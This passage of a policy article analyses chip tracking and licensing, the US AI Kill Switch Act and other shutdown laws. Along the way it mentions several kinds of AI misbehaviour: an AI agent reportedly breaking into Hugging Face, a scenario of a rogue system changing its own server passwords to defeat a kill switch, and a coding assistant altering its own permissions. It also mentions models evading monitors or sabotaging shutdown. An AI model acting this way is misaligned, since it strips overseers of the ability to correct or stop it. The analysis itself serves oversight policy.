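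A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't speed it up, so timing the reply can prove that the chip is near the server but not that it is far away. This works best with servers close to the permitted data centres. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in. If the chip might also take anywhere from 0 to 5 milliseconds to sign its reply, the server can't subtract the exact signing time, which can add 500 kilometres to the estimated distance.

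The government holds no key in this scheme. The only secret is the chip's own key. A smuggler who extracted it could install it on a computer in the permitted country, and that computer would answer in the chip's place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The exporter would notice that it had stopped answering, but the chip would keep working.

Location checks would be more effective if the chip also had an expiring licence. In the earlier example of 10,000 diverted chips with seven-day licences, the smuggler got up to 400,000 chip-days, mostly because the exporter took 30 days to discover the diversion. If a daily location check cut the delay to one day, the maximum would fall to 110,000. But the authoriser would have to act on the first missed check, and honest owners also miss checks when their networks fail.

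### Is tracking feasible?

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might be technically impossible, according to Eastland. On 30 November 2026, three days before a Senate hearing with its chief executive, Nvidia announced that it would require its neocloud customers outside the United States to use tracking software. Neoclouds are companies that rent out AI chips. The software, Fleet Intelligence, can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them.

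The announcement is strong evidence that tracking is possible in a data centre whose operator cooperates. The objection that it is impossible still has some force where the operator doesn't, because the software can report only on machines that run it, and a buyer who has decided to break the contract can remove it. Nvidia could refuse to sell such a buyer more chips, but that may not deter a smuggler who already has all the chips he wanted.

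### Requiring a licence to run

In 2025 Foster described plans for a bill to verify the location of chips and to stop a chip from starting up unless it has a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act covers location, but the start-up check would need something like the licensing schemes for chips.

Checking a chip's licence at start-up works fairly well against smuggling, because a smuggled chip has to restart on arrival. But an owner who began misusing a licensed cluster could continue until the next restart, unless the licence could also expire while the chips were running.

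A bill of this kind would also have to specify who holds the private key. If the Commerce Department held it, a government office would have to answer licence requests around the clock. If Nvidia held it, a company would carry out the government's decisions and could make mistakes or exceptions of its own. Either way, officials would gain power over chips that customers have already bought, whereas ordinary export controls affect only future deliveries.

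### Ordering a company to stop a model

The US government has already shut off AI models without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

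Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order, so no key was involved. The same order would have done little to stop the use of a model whose weights anyone could download.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would set rules for orders to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

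If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million pays for 40 million hours. At 40% of the chip's rated speed, that is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly six times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, larger models will fall below the $100 million threshold. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year.

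A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers.

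Ordinary administrative controls would satisfy the bill. Withholding the key to encrypted weights would not be enough, because a model already in memory would keep running.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue for a company that earned $500 million a year from its model. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine would cost it far less than switching the model off. Fines also require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Against a very large company, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to intervene is probably more useful.

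The bill doesn't mention stopping a training run, and it covers only companies that offer the model to others. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop both training and use, but the governor vetoed it.

The federal bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and he will join the leadership of the incoming Democratic majority in the House in January.

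### Other bills and the EU's power of recall

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. He asked the Senate to pass it without a full debate, which requires every senator's consent. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected on 16 September 2026 and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

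Letting the company decide when to shut down its model avoids giving a politician that power. But the company loses money every hour the model is off, so it has a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear.

The FRONTIER Act would cover AI development as well as finished models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) includes a model's evasion of its developer's control among the dangers it covers, but excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

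The bill's sponsors are also arguing about whether states can make stricter rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. Lieu opposes any bill that makes federal standards the maximum.

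The European Commission already has a comparable power over models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the American bill's highest daily fine.

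### Chips that a foreign government could stop

In a 2025 post opposing kill switches, Nvidia compares them to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts phone features such as remote wiping, because the owner chooses to use them, but objects to a control that the owner can't remove.

The distinction is fair, but a lock the owner could remove would be useless against smuggling. The comparison also fits a secret or arbitrary power better than a published one. If a buyer knows before the sale that the chip needs a weekly licence, and the contract specifies when the seller may refuse it, the arrangement is closer to a lease. The buyer may still prefer a competitor's chip without the condition, a commercial risk that Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, raised in his critique of RAND's licensing proposal.

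China's reaction shows that even a proposed lock can cost sales. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and published its post against kill switches a few days later.

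Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a remote off switch. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to encourage doubts about foreign chips. But its concern about future chips was reasonable, since Foster was openly planning a bill that would let the United States stop them from working.

The same concern applies to friendly countries. Suppose a country runs its tax system and hospital records on 50,000 American chips with seven-day licences. In a trade dispute, the US government could threaten to stop signing new licences, and the country would have a week to give in or find other computers. Refusing to sell more chips would put pressure on the country much more slowly, because the installed ones would keep working. The Anthropic order makes this worry harder to dismiss, since one government's decision cut off users all over the world.

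One option is to require several states to sign each licence. If any three of seven states could sign, no single government could use the chips as leverage, but three lenient governments could keep a dangerous system running. If a licence needed five signatures, any three governments could stop the chips by refusing to sign. That would make it easier to shut systems down in an emergency, but also easier for a few governments to cut off the chips in a trade dispute.

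The agreement would also have to cover firmware. If a single American company can sign new firmware for the chips, the US government could order it to sign a version that ignores the other states' keys. The participating states would need joint control over updates to any part of the chip that checks licences. That would be a much larger concession for the manufacturer than accepting a few extra public keys.

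A country that depends on the chips might ask for a veto over any shutdown on its territory. A veto would remove the leverage, but it would also make the lock useless if that country's government misused the chips. Longer licences might be a workable compromise. If civilian data centres received 30-day licences, their government could not block a joint decision to stop them, but it would have up to 30 days to move essential services elsewhere.

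### Wrongful and hijacked shutdowns

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that the AI Kill Switch Act would help with real emergencies. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says that officials are far more likely to use the power wrongly or cause unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety.

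The bill limits misuse by requiring a proportionate response, a report to Congress and an opportunity to appeal. A bad order can still take effect, because an appeal doesn't suspend it. Thierer's objection about minimum standards applies to most safety rules. It is weaker here because 79% of the organisations in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports the survey, which comes from Kiteworks, a company that sells data-security software. The survey covered organisations that use AI agents rather than the large developers that the bill regulates, but it suggests that many of the organisations surveyed do not yet meet even a modest standard.

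Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they almost certainly would not, because of the $500 million revenue threshold. But the software might run on a large company's model, and an order to stop that model would stop the software too. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that such workflows could fail overnight.

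The bill's main protection against this is a graduated response. The department must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the bill mentions slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But if the earlier version has the same flaw, the company has to choose between a dangerous service and none. Hospitals and other essential users should therefore have a fallback that comes from a different supplier or doesn't use AI.

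A hijacker could also use the shutdown mechanism to disable systems maliciously. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the hijacker would have to fake a government order convincingly or break into the company's own controls. Staff can telephone the department to check an order, but a chip cannot check a stop command that way. If chips depend on expiring licences, a hijacker could attack the server that issues them and wait for the existing licences to expire.

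An AI system might disable its own shutdown mechanism. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue system changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the shutdown controls on separate equipment, with separate accounts, that the model cannot reach. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to have a shutdown capability but does not explicitly require this separation.

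### Cutting the electricity

Governments could cut the power instead of using keys. This needs no new chips and works on any computer whose location they know. Operators can do it from inside the building by opening the circuit breakers, which stops everything within seconds.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity from outside is less reliable. Large data centres have batteries that cover the first few minutes and generators that often have fuel for a day or two. Some have their own gas turbines. A utility that disconnected such a site might have to wait days for the machines to stop, unless someone also went in and shut off the generators.

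| | Cutting the electricity | Withholding chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Seconds from inside the building, possibly days from outside | Until the allowance runs out |
| Must know where the chips are | Yes | No |
| What else stops | Everything on the same supply | Nothing, except services that use those chips |
| Who can restart the machines | Anyone who can restore power | Only someone with a new licence |
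| New hardware | None | A lock in every chip |

Cutting power to a shared data centre would stop every customer's systems in the building, and a wider blackout could reach homes and hospitals. The model would remain intact on disk, so the operator could start it again with a generator or copy the files to another site. Combining a power cut with expiring chip licences works well because the cut stops the chips at once, and they would still need permission to run after the power came back.

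Neither method works on ordinary computers that were never part of the scheme. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. The largest models need far more memory than a phone has, so her point applies mainly to small models and to the software that large ones control.

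Since 2025, Texas has required the largest new electricity users, including data centres, to let utilities disconnect them when the grid is close to failing. A similar law could cover AI emergencies without requiring changes to chip design. It would have to address backup generators, because grid operators usually allow disconnected data centres to run on them.

### What a lawful order needs

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. A workable law has to specify all three, and it should also provide for appeal, testing and restart.

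A "covered incident" triggers the AI Kill Switch Act. This can be unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It can also be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, or a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal the developer did not intend.

That last category is so broad that it would cover a coding assistant that changed its own permission settings to finish a task faster, even if it did no harm. The definition is also too narrow in one respect. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so a model that was clearly about to cause a disaster, but had not yet disobeyed or hidden anything, would not qualify. Imminent risk is harder to prove than damage, but the FRONTIER Act's test for it would allow earlier action.

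If a chip needs a renewed licence to keep running, whoever authorises renewals can stop it by doing nothing. A law that regulates only shutdown orders would let an official stop the chip this way without issuing an order that the owner could challenge. The law should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a shutdown order, requiring the same evidence and reasons. It should also set a deadline for answering renewal requests, so that a slow response does not have the effect of a refusal.

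The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't need their agreement, which allows quick action but offers little protection against a bad decision. If several custodians hold the keys, the law must also say whether they may refuse the Secretary's order. Custodians who always have to obey would protect the keys against theft but not against misuse by the government.

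An owner who objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. This review is weak because the Secretary who issued the order also reviews it. The owner can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

With chip licences, an appeal could finish before the shutdown took effect. A chip that had just renewed a weekly licence could run for seven more days, which would leave two days to file an appeal and five to decide it. A dispute over unpaid fees or missing paperwork could safely wait that long. In an emergency, the authoriser would need a faster way to stop the chips, and the owner would have to appeal while they were off.

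The bill requires no regular tests of the shutdown capability. A useful test would switch off part of a working service, time the shutdown and check that essential users had moved to their fallback. But because the bill excludes structured testing from covered incidents, a company would not have to report a model that resisted being switched off during such a test, although regulators would very much want to know. The bill also gives the department 90 days to issue binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the rules before they had seen the standards.

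After a shutdown order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators can study the failure and the model can be restarted. A company that destroyed the only key to an encrypted model would probably break this rule. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions that a repaired model must meet before it restarts. An order could expire after, for example, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. If the shutdown used licences, the law would also have to require the authoriser to sign new ones when the order ended, because the chips would otherwise stay off.
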